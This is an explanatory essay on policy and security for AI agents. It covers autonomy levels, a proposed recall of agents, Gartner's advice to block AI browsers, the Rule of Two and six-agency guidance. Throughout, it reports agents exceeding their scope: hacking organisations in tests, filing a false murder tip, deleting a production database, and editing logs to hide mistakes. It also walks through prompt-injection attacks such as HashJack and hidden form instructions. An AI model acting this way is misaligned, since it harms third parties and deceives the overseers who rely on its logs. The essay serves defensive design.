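An earlier proposal would restrict agents according to how much control they have. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They divide systems into five levels, which the last column below applies to an email assistant.

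| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything | Summarises a message |
| Router | Which of two or more paths to take | What happens on each path | Sorts mail into urgent and other |
| Tool call | Which function to run and with what values | Which functions the program offers | Searches for one sender |
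| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | Which functions exist | Finds a message, checks the calendar and drafts a reply |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, unless something outside limits the code | Writes its own program to reorganise the mailbox |

The researchers compiled a list of 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, from definitions of agents, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. They then considered how greater autonomy affects each one. Safety, privacy and security all get worse, while some other effects are mixed. A more autonomous agent can save more time, but its mistakes can cascade through many steps and take longer to find and repair.

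Their most specific argument is about security. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block communication with third parties. An agent that writes and runs new code can create ways to communicate with third parties that the developers never considered. Existing tools can also provide such ways, as the ping command that leaked secrets from Claude Code shows, but new code makes many more possible.

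On safety, the paper cites a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people cross-checked other warning systems and found the error. The example shows why a person should be able to overrule a machine when the stakes are extreme. It is less relevant to an agent that reorganises a mailbox, and the paper does not measure how often systems at each level cause harm. It is plausible that risk rises as a system is given more control, but the paper gives no way to calculate how fast.

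Mitchell and colleagues oppose developing fully autonomous agents, while Marcus opposes selling open-ended agents that can reach the internet. Mitchell and colleagues accept semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control, which can include agents at the fourth level. If the agent that filed the murder tip could only open pages, type and click, it belonged to that level, and their proposal would have allowed it. Marcus's recall would cover a similar agent if it were on sale. A laboratory that tested an unreleased agent with unlimited power to write and run code would violate Mitchell and colleagues' proposal but not Marcus's.

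Coding agents are harder to classify. The paper's table of levels counts any system that creates and executes new code as fully autonomous, which would include most coding agents now in use, but its text adds that the code must go beyond predefined constraints. By the text's definition, a coding agent is acceptable in a well-built sandbox but not without one. The rule then depends on the system around the model, much as the design-first position does. Mitchell and colleagues ask for reliable override systems, clear boundaries on what agents may do, and new methods for verifying that agents stay inside them.

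### What counts as the defect

An engineer can measure how far a car travels before it stops and compare the result with a standard. If the car travels too far, its brakes are defective, whatever the cause. No comparable standard exists for an open-ended agent, and the incidents point to different faults. The police tip revealed a gap in the instructions, while the July break-ins began with a wrongly connected test environment.

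Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's earlier incidents to a failure of operational security and to two problems in the models: motivated reasoning, in which a model reasons toward a convenient conclusion, and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. A laboratory can fix its test environment without changing its products, but faults in a model may affect everything built on it. Anthropic's diagnosis therefore partly supports Marcus, though it does not show how often the faults appear in products with their safeguards on.

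How often incidents occur also matters to a regulator deciding on a recall, and the available figures vary enormously. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that Anthropic found its three July incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, or roughly one incident per 47,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations.

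Much of the gap probably comes from internet access. The environments in the large review were supposed to be sealed off from the internet, whereas the Institute deliberately connected its own. The models and tasks also differed, so nobody can attribute the whole gap to one cause. But the comparison supports Marcus's focus on internet access as the feature to worry about. It also suggests the less drastic remedy of disconnecting agents that do not need the internet.

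Larger counts are less informative. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, cites an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and other companies, most with no known real-world harm. Without the number of runs, this total could reflect either a high failure rate or heavy use. Marcus reasonably asks about the rest of the incidents.

Some evidence comes from outside the companies. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found traces of agents using aggressive methods to collect public data from government sites. They searched data from a Portuguese web archive and a site that scans web addresses. The methods included two crude hacking attempts, one against the US Department of Education's civil rights data and the other against Library and Archives Canada. Both failed, and the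 researchers found no case of an agent reaching non-public information. Before ordering a recall in response, a regulator would have to establish whether the agents were products on sale or models under test.

### When the recall would end

Marcus would end the recall when agents "can be fixed", but he does not say what would count as a fix. His comments elsewhere suggest a more achievable standard than a perfect model, which may never exist. Speaking to PBS, he pointed to finance, where firms must follow best practices that change over time. In his November post, he repeated his longstanding call for independent scientific panels to review AI products much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews drugs.

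A regulator could turn these ideas into a condition for going back on sale. For a browser agent, the condition might be:

- software outside the model checks every form submission, purchase and download
- the agent can reach only sites that its task requires, including after a redirect
- the operator reviews alerts within a day
- independent testers have attacked the whole system and published their results

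An inspector could check each item. The first would have stopped the murder tip if it held back forms sent to public authorities, and with the third, someone might have noticed within a day or two instead of after 72 days. None requires a perfect model, but they would make the agent less open-ended. A company that met them all might be selling a noticeably different product from the one the regulator withdrew.

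Anthropic's suspension of internet access in its internal tests is a small pause of this sort, with a stated condition for ending it. But the company has not published a numerical threshold for "reliably", and it decides for itself when the condition is met. A recall would have the same weakness if the manufacturer decided when to end it.

### Who could order it

In the United States, a safety regulator can order carmakers to recall vehicles when it finds a defect. Marcus says the administration should impose a recall on AI agents, but he names no agency or law that would give it the power to do so.

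Recent events suggest that a government can sometimes get a model shut off without such a law. Pressure can work quickly when one company runs the model on its own servers. Developments Today's *A policy shock hit one of the AI industry’s biggest launches* describes how a fast-moving government warning and a pressure campaign effectively shut off one company's frontier models. PBS also reported in a headline that Anthropic had disabled a new model after a White House security directive.

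Emergency action without a clear threshold is a poor way to recall a whole class of products. Developments Today notes that companies find it hard to plan when the threshold is unclear. A formal process would have to identify the defect, list the products that have it and give manufacturers a way to show they had repaired it. This would take longer, but smaller and foreign companies would know whether the order applied to them, and a court could review the order.

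The government's interest in disclosure may be more useful than Marcus acknowledges. A regulator cannot identify a defective product without reports of what went wrong, and car regulators rely on such reports. But companies can only report what they notice. Anthropic could not have reported the murder tip in August because it did not yet know about it.

### Models that nobody can take back

Agents are easier to recall than cars in one respect. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can withdraw it from every customer in minutes and repair it for all of them at once, whereas owners of a recalled car have to take it to a garage.

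Open-weight models are much harder to withdraw because anyone can download the files. A government could order websites to stop distributing a model, but copies would remain on private computers around the world. Software such as OpenClaw, which turns a model into an agent, is also often free. A recall would remove the hosted products first and leave many home-made agents running. These may be less safe, since the open-weight models in Google DeepMind's tests were much easier to attack than Gemini 4 Argon.

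Even a hosted model can be difficult to recall as an agent, because the program that carries out its tool calls may run on the customer's computer. The provider would have to refuse requests that contain lists of tools, or forbid use as an agent in its terms and look for violations, but customers could disguise a tool call as ordinary text. Cutting off the model entirely would also disable chatbots and translation services that take no actions.

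A recall would also disrupt businesses that already depend on agents. An agent might be halfway through a batch of refunds when its maker switches it off, and the logins it used would still work until someone cancelled them. A sensible recall order would give businesses time to finish or hand over work, except where the danger was immediate. Underhill's reply to the slowdown debate also applies to a recall, because in the meantime security teams would still have to find the agents running in their organisations, limit their access and watch what they do. They would also have to defend against agents that criminals run, which a recall would not remove.

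That is a good reason not to treat a recall as a substitute for careful design. A recall could still help, because withdrawing the riskiest products would leave security teams with fewer agents to protect.

### When waiting is worth the cost

For a single agent, the choice between a pause and careful deployment can be written as an inequality. Let B be the agent's benefit each month, C the monthly cost of designing and running the protections around it, q the chance of a serious incident that remains each month, and H the harm such an incident would cause. If pausing brings no benefit and no risk, deploying with good design is better when

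B − C > q × H

Suppose that the benefit is $100,000 a month, the protections cost $20,000, and the chance of an incident without them is 2%. These figures are invented. If the protections remove 90% of the risk, the remaining chance is 0.2%. The break-even harm, at which deploying and pausing are equally good, is then

(100,000 − 20,000) ÷ 0.002 = $40 million

If they remove only half the risk, the remaining chance is 1% and the break-even harm falls to $8 million.

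| | Protections remove 90% of the risk | Protections remove 50% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining chance of an incident each month | 0.2% | 1% |
| Harm above which the protections are worth their cost | $1.1 million | $2 million |
| Harm above which pausing is better | $40 million | $8 million |
| Chance of at least one incident in five years | 11% | 45% |

The result depends heavily on how well the protections work, which is often what an operator knows least about. Suppose the operator thinks the protections are equally likely to be 90% or 50% effective. The average remaining chance is 0.6%, which gives a break-even harm of about $13 million. That is much closer to the $8 million for 50% than to the $40 million for 90%, so uncertainty about the protections is a reason for caution.

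The inequality includes all the harm, but the company deploying the agent may ignore harm to others. Philadelphia's police and the victim's family got nothing from Anthropic's test, yet a false tip could hurt them. In the 90% case, a company that expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm its agent causes will keep deploying it until the total harm reaches $400 million, ten times the level at which a pause becomes better for society as a whole. Making companies liable for the full harm would narrow this gap if they can pay and someone can trace the damage to their agent. A pause can also harm people who had no say in the decision, by taking away a useful service.

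An operator with thousands of agents can budget for small, repairable losses because they even out over time, but averages are less useful if one incident could bankrupt the operator or kill someone. A company can end a pause if better protections arrive, but it cannot undo some harms, such as a leak of medical records. Waiting therefore has extra value that the inequality omits, which can justify a pause even when the expected harm is somewhat below the break-even level. This extra value is small if nobody is using the time to improve the protections.

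For the worst outcomes, the required failure rate is too low to test. Marcus quotes David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, who says that a loss of control over AI could do far more harm than a nuclear meltdown. If the harm were $10 billion, the monthly chance of an incident in the example would have to be below 8 in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence from experience alone would take about 375,000 agent-months without a serious incident, assuming that the months are independent and conditions do not change.

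An operator can reduce the potential harm more easily than prove such a low failure rate. An agent that can only draft emails cannot cause a $10 billion loss by itself, however badly its model behaves, and a spending limit caps what a purchasing agent can lose. Open-ended agents with internet access are the hardest to limit because their makers do not know in advance which systems they will reach or what they will do there. Marcus's case for waiting is therefore considerably stronger for these agents than for agents in general.

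## Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

An AI browser is an open-ended agent with internet access that an office worker can install in a few minutes. On 1 December 2025, ten months before Marcus called for a recall, Gartner advised companies in its research note *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now* to block these browsers. This was a much smaller request than a recall because it covered one class of product and companies could act on it without waiting for a government.

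### What an AI browser can reach

Thurrott's *Gartner* reports that Gartner defines an AI browser as one with a sidebar where the user can ask a model about the page on screen, and an agent that can navigate websites and complete tasks on them, including sites that require a login. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas were prominent examples at the time. But Microsoft Edge, which comes free with Windows, already met the definition, and Google was adding similar features to Chrome.

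An ordinary browser also holds a user's logins while it displays pages that strangers wrote. It does this fairly safely by keeping websites apart, so a script on a recipe site cannot read the bank account open in the next tab. An AI browser's agent works across that separation. Alex Lisle, an executive at the deepfake-detection company Reality Defender, points out in TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers* that these browsers use the contents of every open tab. If hidden text on the recipe site leads the agent to read the bank page, the separation doesn't help, because the agent has the user's permission to read both.

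Avoiding dubious websites is only a partial defence. In November 2025 the security company Cato Networks revealed HashJack, an attack that hides instructions inside the web address of a genuine site. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*, the instructions can make an AI browser give the user false information or phishing links, or leak data. A list of approved sites would let such a link through because the site is genuine.

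### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Designers can still control what a model is able to do when it might follow a stranger's instructions. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three features that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An attacker who hijacks an agent with all three can make it fetch the data and send it out, but this theft fails if any one of them is missing.

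An agent can send data out through almost any web access, as the invisible image in the ChatGPT memory attack showed. Willison warns that even a link for the user to click is enough. He is also suspicious of products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned a similar idea into a rule for developers. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a single session:

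- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

A new session starts with an empty context. If an agent needs all three properties in the same session, it should not act alone. At a minimum, its actions need human approval or another reliable check. "Change state" means altering something outside the agent, such as deleting a file or placing an order. This makes Meta's rule broader than Willison's, which is about stolen data. Meta's rule also covers a hijacked agent that deletes a user's files without sending anything to anyone.

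Suppose a user asks an AI browser to register them for a trade fair. The form requires a membership number, which the organiser emailed last month.

| Step | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the fair's web page | Untrusted content | A |
| Opens the user's webmail to find the number | Private data, and more untrusted content | B, and A again |
| Submits the form | External communication | C |

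By the last step the agent has the whole trifecta and all three of Meta's properties. The page could contain hidden instructions to paste the user's latest password-reset email into the comments box, and submitting the form would send the email to whoever runs the site. A rule that the agent may only send data to sites the user has named would not prevent this, because the user asked it to submit that form.

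The developer can't remove property A here, because the agent has to read the page to do the task and the mailbox contains many messages from strangers. The developer could remove B by running the agent without the user's logins. The user would then have to look up the membership number and type it into the request, but an attacker could steal little else through the page. Meta's example of a web research assistant works this way, in a sandbox that holds no login details.

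Controlling C is more convenient for the user. The agent fills in the form, and software outside the model holds it until the user has read it. Guarding the submit button is not enough, because an agent can also leak a reset code by opening an attacker's web address with the code inside it. Meta's example travel assistant needs confirmation for every action and cannot visit addresses it has composed itself.

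The developer could also split the job into two sessions. The first, which could not send anything out, would open the mailbox, return the membership number and end. The second would start with an empty context, read the fair's page and submit the form. A malicious email might make the first session return the wrong number, but nothing on the fair's page could reach the mailbox.

Meta doesn't present the rule as complete protection. A user may approve a harmful action without reading it, and the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes. The agent that sent Philadelphia's police a false murder tip would have satisfied the rule, because it had properties A and C but apparently not B.

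### Gartner's reasons

Infosecurity Magazine lists six dangers from the research note. Only two involve an outsider, who might hijack the agent with hidden instructions or use a phishing site to trick the browser into giving away an employee's password. The agent might also reason badly and do the wrong thing, or book the wrong flights at the company's expense. Employees might use it to complete their compulsory security training. Confidential material might end up on the AI provider's servers.

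The products send material to those servers in normal use. Computerworld's *Keep AI browsers out of your enterprise, warns Gartner* reports that AI browsers send page content, browsing history and the contents of open tabs to cloud services. An employee who asks about one page may therefore also send a customer's file open in another tab. The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two do not address this, because no attacker is involved and the data goes to the browser's own supplier.

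Gartner also wanted companies to allow for undiscovered flaws. In Computer Weekly's *Why organisations must block AI browsers*, Dennis Xu, one of the note's three authors, gives the example of a critical vulnerability found days after Atlas launched, which could have let outsiders into users' accounts.

### Exceptions and duration

The advice was less absolute than the note's title. Xu advises companies to review the security of the cloud service behind a browser and block the browser if the service isn't secure enough. Otherwise, employees who understand AI well can try the browser on low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data or critical applications. They should watch the agent and stop it if it behaves oddly. The company should switch off data retention and decide whether the browser may connect to its email system. Xu also prefers suppliers a company already trusts, such as Microsoft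 for a business that keeps its documents in Microsoft 365.

Gartner's note recommended a block for "the foreseeable future" and set no end date. Xu would lift it once the tools mature and their safeguards are proven. Thurrott quotes Gartner's estimate that understanding the risks would take "years, not months". The analysts doubted that anyone could remove every risk and said that cautious organisations might need to keep the block for longer.

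Gartner does not appear to have revised the advice since then. Xu repeated it in an article published before a Gartner conference in March 2026. The firm has also written about secure enterprise browsers, which give employers more control over browser activity. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Gartner® Market Guide for Secure Enterprise Browsers* (2026) quotes Gartner's prediction that 25% of organisations will add one to their remote-access tools by 2028, up from about 10%. That forecast concerns a different kind of product and doesn't change the advice to block AI browsers.

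AI browser products have changed more than Gartner's advice has. In July 2026 OpenAI closed Atlas and began moving its agentic features into the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension (MediaPost, *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes*, 2026). By October the extension could read open tabs, fill in forms, send messages and download files (International Business Times, *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*, 2026). A company that blocked only Atlas would now be blocking a discontinued product, while its employees could add a similar agent to Chrome.

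### Whether a ban drives use out of sight

Critics of the advice doubted that a ban could work. Javvad Malik of the security training company KnowBe4 told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans rarely last, and recommended assessing the AI service behind each browser. Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) calls the block futile because the technology has already spread throughout companies. If employees use the tools anyway on devices that security staff cannot monitor, a ban could leave a company knowing less about its risks.

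Employees installed Atlas without waiting for permission. Computerworld cites figures from the security firm Cyberhaven for October 2025, the month the browser came out. At least one person had installed it in 27.7% of organisations, and in some up to 10% of employees were using it. The share of organisations with a user was 67% in technology, 50% in pharmaceuticals and 40% in finance. Even a large company counts towards these shares of organisations if only one employee installed Atlas, so they are a better measure of how quickly the browser spread than of how much work people did with it.

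The figures also predate Gartner's note, so they cannot show what a ban does. Randolph Barr, security chief at Cequence Security, told TechNewsWorld that people will try AI browsers at home and bring the habit to work through personal devices and browser synchronisation. That is plausible, but it could happen with or without a ban. To show that bans increase hidden use, someone would have to compare similar companies with and without bans, and include AI browser use on employees' own devices.

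The objection is stronger against a written rule than against a technical block. A company can prevent unapproved software from running on its computers and require employees to use those computers for payroll or customer records. Some employees would still use an AI browser at home, but the browser would be less able to reach the company's most sensitive systems.

The complaint that the ban misses similar products is harder to answer. Willison's list of products with exploitable versions of the trifecta includes Microsoft 365 Copilot and Slack, neither of which is a browser. Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma Browser* argues that companies can easily block Comet or Atlas but will find it much harder to restrict Chrome. The company has an interest in saying this because it sells a rival browser, but OpenAI's move to a Chrome extension supports the point. Security staff now have to control individual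 extensions and settings, which is more work than banning one program.

According to Red Hot Cyber, Gartner's analysts proposed partial measures, such as limiting email functions, but concluded that it was best to block AI browsers completely until a company had fully assessed the risks. After that, the company would probably need a longer list of forbidden uses and regular checks that employees were following it. Blocking a tool before anyone depends on it causes little disruption, and a company cannot take back data that leaks during the assessment.

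This reply assumes the company can finish the assessment. Will Tran of Spin.AI, another security company, told TechNewsWorld that suppliers will not let customers audit the inner workings of their models. Akhil Verghese, who runs the AI consultancy Krazimo, doubted that customers could keep up with changing terms of service. If approval depends on understanding the model, a temporary block could easily become permanent.

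A company can more easily check the controls around the model, such as which sites the agent can open, what data leaves the computer, and whether the agent can submit a form without approval. Lionel Litty of Menlo Security, which sells browser protection, recommends limiting which sites the browser can reach, strictly controlling outgoing data, and scanning everything the browser downloads, even when the company trusts the supplier.

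### How browser makers responded

Three weeks after Gartner's note, OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. OpenAI planned to find new attacks before criminals did.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack Atlas's agent, so the attacker learned from its own successes and failures. The attacker writes a hidden instruction and tries it in a simulator, which returns a full record of how the agent would reason and act. It uses that record to revise the instruction, repeating the process several times before choosing a final version. OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outsiders because they cannot see the agent's reasoning. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that worked and strengthens the safeguards around it.

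In one attack that this process found, a malicious email told the agent to send the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email while working on it and sent the resignation instead. Nobody stole any data, but the resignation would still have caused trouble for the user. Meta's rule covers this kind of harm by including changes of state.

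OpenAI's safety advice fits the Rule of Two fairly well. In logged-out mode, the agent works without access to the user's accounts, which removes most of property B. Atlas's agent is also supposed to ask before it buys something or sends an email, which puts a person in control of part of C. Fortune (2025) also describes Watch Mode, which is meant to keep users aware of what the agent is doing on sensitive sites. OpenAI advises against broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because they make it easier for hidden text to influence the agent.

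However, users have to choose logged-out mode themselves, and many of the tasks they want done require a login. OpenAI also doesn't explain whether software outside the model enforces the confirmations. If the model itself triggers them, a hijacked model might skip them.

OpenAI has since given companies advice closer to the design-first position. Its August guide, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), warns that a valid login does not show what an agent is allowed to do, and that security teams must also verify whom the agent is acting for and keep its tasks within permitted bounds.

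The post about Atlas gives no attack success rate, so outsiders cannot tell how much the December update helped. Anthropic and Google have published the figures for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Argon described earlier, but these do not show whose browser agent is safer. In Anthropic's test, attacks got past the model and its safeguards together in none of 129 browsing scenarios. In Google's test, an attacker with up to 320 attempts got the model alone to take a harmless, unrelated action in 34 of 100 scenarios. A company choosing a browser would need a figure for the finished product, tested with an employee's accounts logged in and an attacker who can keep trying, since even a low failure rate does not guarantee that attacks will be blocked.

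Better figures would also address only some of Gartner's concerns. Even an agent that resisted every attack could book the wrong flight, and its supplier would still receive the contents of the user's tabs.

### What a narrow pause can do

An employer already decides what runs on its own computers, so it can impose Gartner's block immediately. A recall needs an authority to order it, and Marcus has not identified one. The block is also narrower and less disruptive, because employees keep an ordinary browser and any other AI tools the company has approved. Each employer can choose when to lift it, so a hospital could keep the block for years while a small design studio started a trial next month. However, the block protects only the organisations that adopt it, whereas a recall would also help people who use AI browsers at home and outsiders whom someone else's agent might harm.

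The end of Atlas shows that a block should cover capabilities rather than product names. A company could apply the Rule of Two to each task employees want an AI browser to do, and review the cloud service separately. The table shows one way to do this.

| Job | Properties | Rule during the block | Review of the cloud service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare prices on public sites, logged out | A, C | Allow browsing, but hold any forms for approval | Only if employees type in confidential details |
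| Summarise an inbox, with no way to send messages or open links | A, B | Allow | Required |
| Copy figures between two internal systems | B, C | Allow if outsiders cannot write to either system | Required |
| Register for an event using details from webmail | A, B, C | Hold the form for approval and restrict other web requests | Required |
| Deal with all incoming email unsupervised | A, B, C | Block | Required, but not sufficient |

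The rule for price comparison is stricter than Meta's because, as with the false murder tip, an agent can submit a form it shouldn't, even if nobody has hijacked it.

With conditions like these, the company can lift the block one job at a time. Once it has a tool that holds forms for approval and has reviewed the cloud service, employees can use the tool to register for events, even while the unsupervised email agent stays blocked. Suppliers also learn which controls they must build to win the company's business. Gartner's own condition, that safeguards be proven, is harder to test and gives suppliers less guidance. Under a general pause on AI browsers, employees couldn't even use them to compare prices until someone had found a safe way to let an agent handle email unsupervised.

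## The six-agency guidance on careful adoption

On 1 May 2026, six government agencies published advice on all kinds of AI agents, not just the one class of product that Gartner's advice covered. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with two American agencies, CISA and the National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but most of the document is about how to build and run agents safely.

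### Five kinds of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five kinds and give an invented scenario for each.

| Kind of risk | What can go wrong | The agencies' scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker steals its identity | An attacker approves payments through a procurement agent |
| Design and configuration | Developers add unsafe components, or check permissions only at start-up | An attacker takes over a support agent's scheduling add-on and reaches billing and refunds |
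| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or someone manipulates it | An insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, so it deletes them |
| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | Agents pass vague tasks back and forth until the system strains, then accept one another's invented results |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell which component caused an action | Several agents share a payment decision, and the logs don't show which one made the mistake |

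Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. This can mean choosing a slower agent. For example, an agent that queues payments until the evening takes a few hours longer than one that pays invoices immediately, but it gives staff time to cancel a wrong payment.

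### The procurement agent

In the privilege scenario, an organisation lets an agent approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and it reviews these permissions only once, at launch. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, gains all of the agent's access, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. This triggers no alerts, because the logs show a trusted agent acting within its permissions.

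This is another confused deputy. Under the agencies' restriction, nobody should have deployed it, because payments and contracts are sensitive. But many companies would like such an agent, and redesigning it shows which parts of the job an agent could do safely. The agencies list dozens of practices under design, development, deployment and operation, without ranking them. It makes sense to start with the decisions that leave the least for later safeguards to protect. Suppose the company receives 500 supplier invoices a month.

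### Whether to use an agent, and what it may do

The company should begin by asking whether it needs an agent. The agencies suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping processes that have little value. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* summarises this as using agents only where strictly necessary, which is stronger than the agencies' wording. An ordinary program can schedule a payment if the supplier, order number and amount on an electronic invoice all match an approved order. An agent might be worth having for other cases, such as scanned invoices in unfamiliar layouts or emails about missing deliveries. Using an agent for work that needs no language model exposes the company to prompt injection unnecessarily. The company can check its records for this mistake. If the agent makes the same tool calls in the same order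 for nearly every invoice, a program could replace it.

The company then lists the actions the agent may take, and software outside the model blocks all others. This agent could read the invoice mailbox, look up orders and deliveries, send suppliers templated questions, and prepare payments to accounts already in the supplier register. It could not add a supplier, change a bank account or edit a contract. It must never take bank details from an invoice, because a fraudster may have altered it.

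Without such a list, the agent can do whatever its login allows. The update agent deleted the firewall logs because it could write almost anywhere in the file system. A missing list is hard to spot from outside, because a log with no refusals could mean that the agent behaves well or that nothing is enforcing the rules. Someone should attempt a forbidden action and check that the system blocks it.

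### Identity, and separating reading from paying

The agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, rather than an employee's login or one shared with other agents. Security leaders at a conference in August gave similar advice, according to IANS Research's *Black Hat* (2026). The agent's credentials should expire when a job ends. If the invoice agent runs for 15 minutes a day, a stolen key would then work for 15 minutes at most. A central service should also check every request, because a permission that was right at start-up may be wrong an hour later.

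If the company skips this step, a stolen key may work for months, and investigators may be unable to tell the agent's actions from an employee's. Warning signs include activity outside the agent's usual hours and payments approved with a finance manager's login while the manager is on holiday. However, a separate identity does not stop a hijacked agent. In the agencies' scenario, the attacker used the agent's genuine identity, so the logs looked normal.

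Separating reading from paying limits what a hijacked agent can do. The agencies suggest dividing the work between roles such as a "Reader" and an "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them. Here the Reader opens invoices and emails but cannot pay anyone. It returns only a supplier number, an order number and an amount, each in a fixed format. The Actuator, which can be an ordinary program, never sees the invoice. It takes the bank account from the supplier register and compares the amount with the order. CaMeL divides work between its two models in much the same way.

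An attacker who controls a tool connected to the Reader can now falsify those three values but cannot choose where the money goes. If a supplier has delivered only $6,000 of an $8,000 order, a false invoice for $8,000 would still pass the check unless the Actuator also compared it with the delivery records. But the extra $2,000 would go to a known supplier, and the company could ask for it back. Without the split, the attacker gets the agent's full access, as in the scenario, and an auditor might then find a payment to an account that appears in one recent email and nowhere else in the company's records.

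The agencies also recommend requiring several agents to agree before any of them takes an action with moderate stakes. If the agents all use the same model and read the same invoice, their agreement means little, because one piece of hidden text could mislead them all. Comparing the invoice with a purchase order that the supplier cannot edit is a better check.

### Approval limits, logs and tests

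Large payments should need a person's approval. Without a limit on what the agent can pay, the company may first learn of a large fraud from its bank statement. The agencies insist that designers or operators decide which actions need approval, because an agent could decide wrongly. Suppose the company sets the limit at $5,000, so a person must approve 40 of its 500 monthly invoices. An attacker could still split $24,000 into six payments of $4,000, and the first sign may be a cluster of payments just below $5,000. The company therefore also needs a limit on each supplier's total over a week or month.

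The logs should record what the tools did, and the agent should not be able to alter them. The agencies recommend running agents where they have no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person reviews it. They also suggest comparing agents' own reports with independent system records. An agent that can edit its log can hide a mistake, as many of OpenAI's agents tried to do during the Hugging Face break-in. Gaps in the log, or payments that appear at the bank but not in the log, would reveal the edits. Someone also has to read the logs. Anthropic had a record of the false murder tip for 72 days before anyone noticed it.

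Before the agent handles live invoices, testers should attack the whole system in a sandbox. The agencies recommend repeating each test and varying the conditions, since agents can respond differently to the same prompt and may change their behaviour during an evaluation. For this agent, testers could plant hidden instructions in invoices, take over a connected tool and try to bypass the approval step. Without these tests, the company may discover weaknesses only after an attack or a supplier's complaint.

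Tests should also cover shutting the agent down. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, gives early results from its own poll in *RSA 2026 the agent revolution is already here*. In the poll, 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system during a security incident, 32% thought they could do it within an hour, and 7% said it would take longer. A company can find out how long it would take by holding a drill. The drill should include cancelling the agent's credentials and any queued payments, because stopping the model does not undo instructions it has already given.

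### Graduated autonomy

Once the agent has passed these tests, the company can widen the agent's access in stages. The agencies recommend continuous evaluation to decide when to expand access or cut it back, but they don't specify what the stages should be or what evidence to use. The company might choose something like this.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed for the next stage | Reason to go back |
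|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | Propose payments for copies of old invoices | No serious error in 1,000 invoices; testers cannot redirect a payment | A successful attack |
| Drafts | Prepare live payments for staff to release | No serious error in 1,000 drafts | A serious error that staff catch |
| Small payments | Pay up to $500 without approval | No serious error in 3,000 payments; staff can stop the agent within ten minutes | A payment nobody can explain |
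| Larger payments | Pay up to $5,000 without approval | None, as staff keep approving anything larger | A gap in the log |

These numbers are invented, but a simple rule shows what such evidence is worth. If an agent makes no serious errors in n independent cases, one can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below roughly

3 ÷ n

A clean record over 1,000 drafts therefore puts the rate of serious errors below about 0.3%, or 1.5 a month at 500 invoices a month. With a $500 limit on each payment, those errors would cost at most $750 a month on average. After 3,000 clean payments, the bound falls to 0.1%, or one serious error every two months. The company can then afford a higher limit, although an average loss of up to $2,500 a month may still be too much for a small business.

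The rule covers ordinary mistakes better than attacks, because next month's attacker may try something that appeared in none of the first 3,000 invoices. The payment limits and outside testing have to protect against new attacks. Changing models also weakens the evidence, since the new model may make different mistakes. At 500 invoices a month, the small-payments stage takes at least six months, and AI companies often release new models faster than that. The company would have to stay on one version until the stage ended, or repeat part of the trial after each upgrade.

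Even if a company has no plan for widening an agent's access, that access tends to grow, and a list of permissions that only gets longer is a warning sign. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use. They found that "always allow" clicks and session-wide permissions steadily widen what an agent may do, and that no system had a principled way to narrow it again. One of the best-known failures of 2025 was the deletion of a production database by the coding company Replit's agent, which they trace to settings that let the agent write to live systems during development work.

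### How well human approval works

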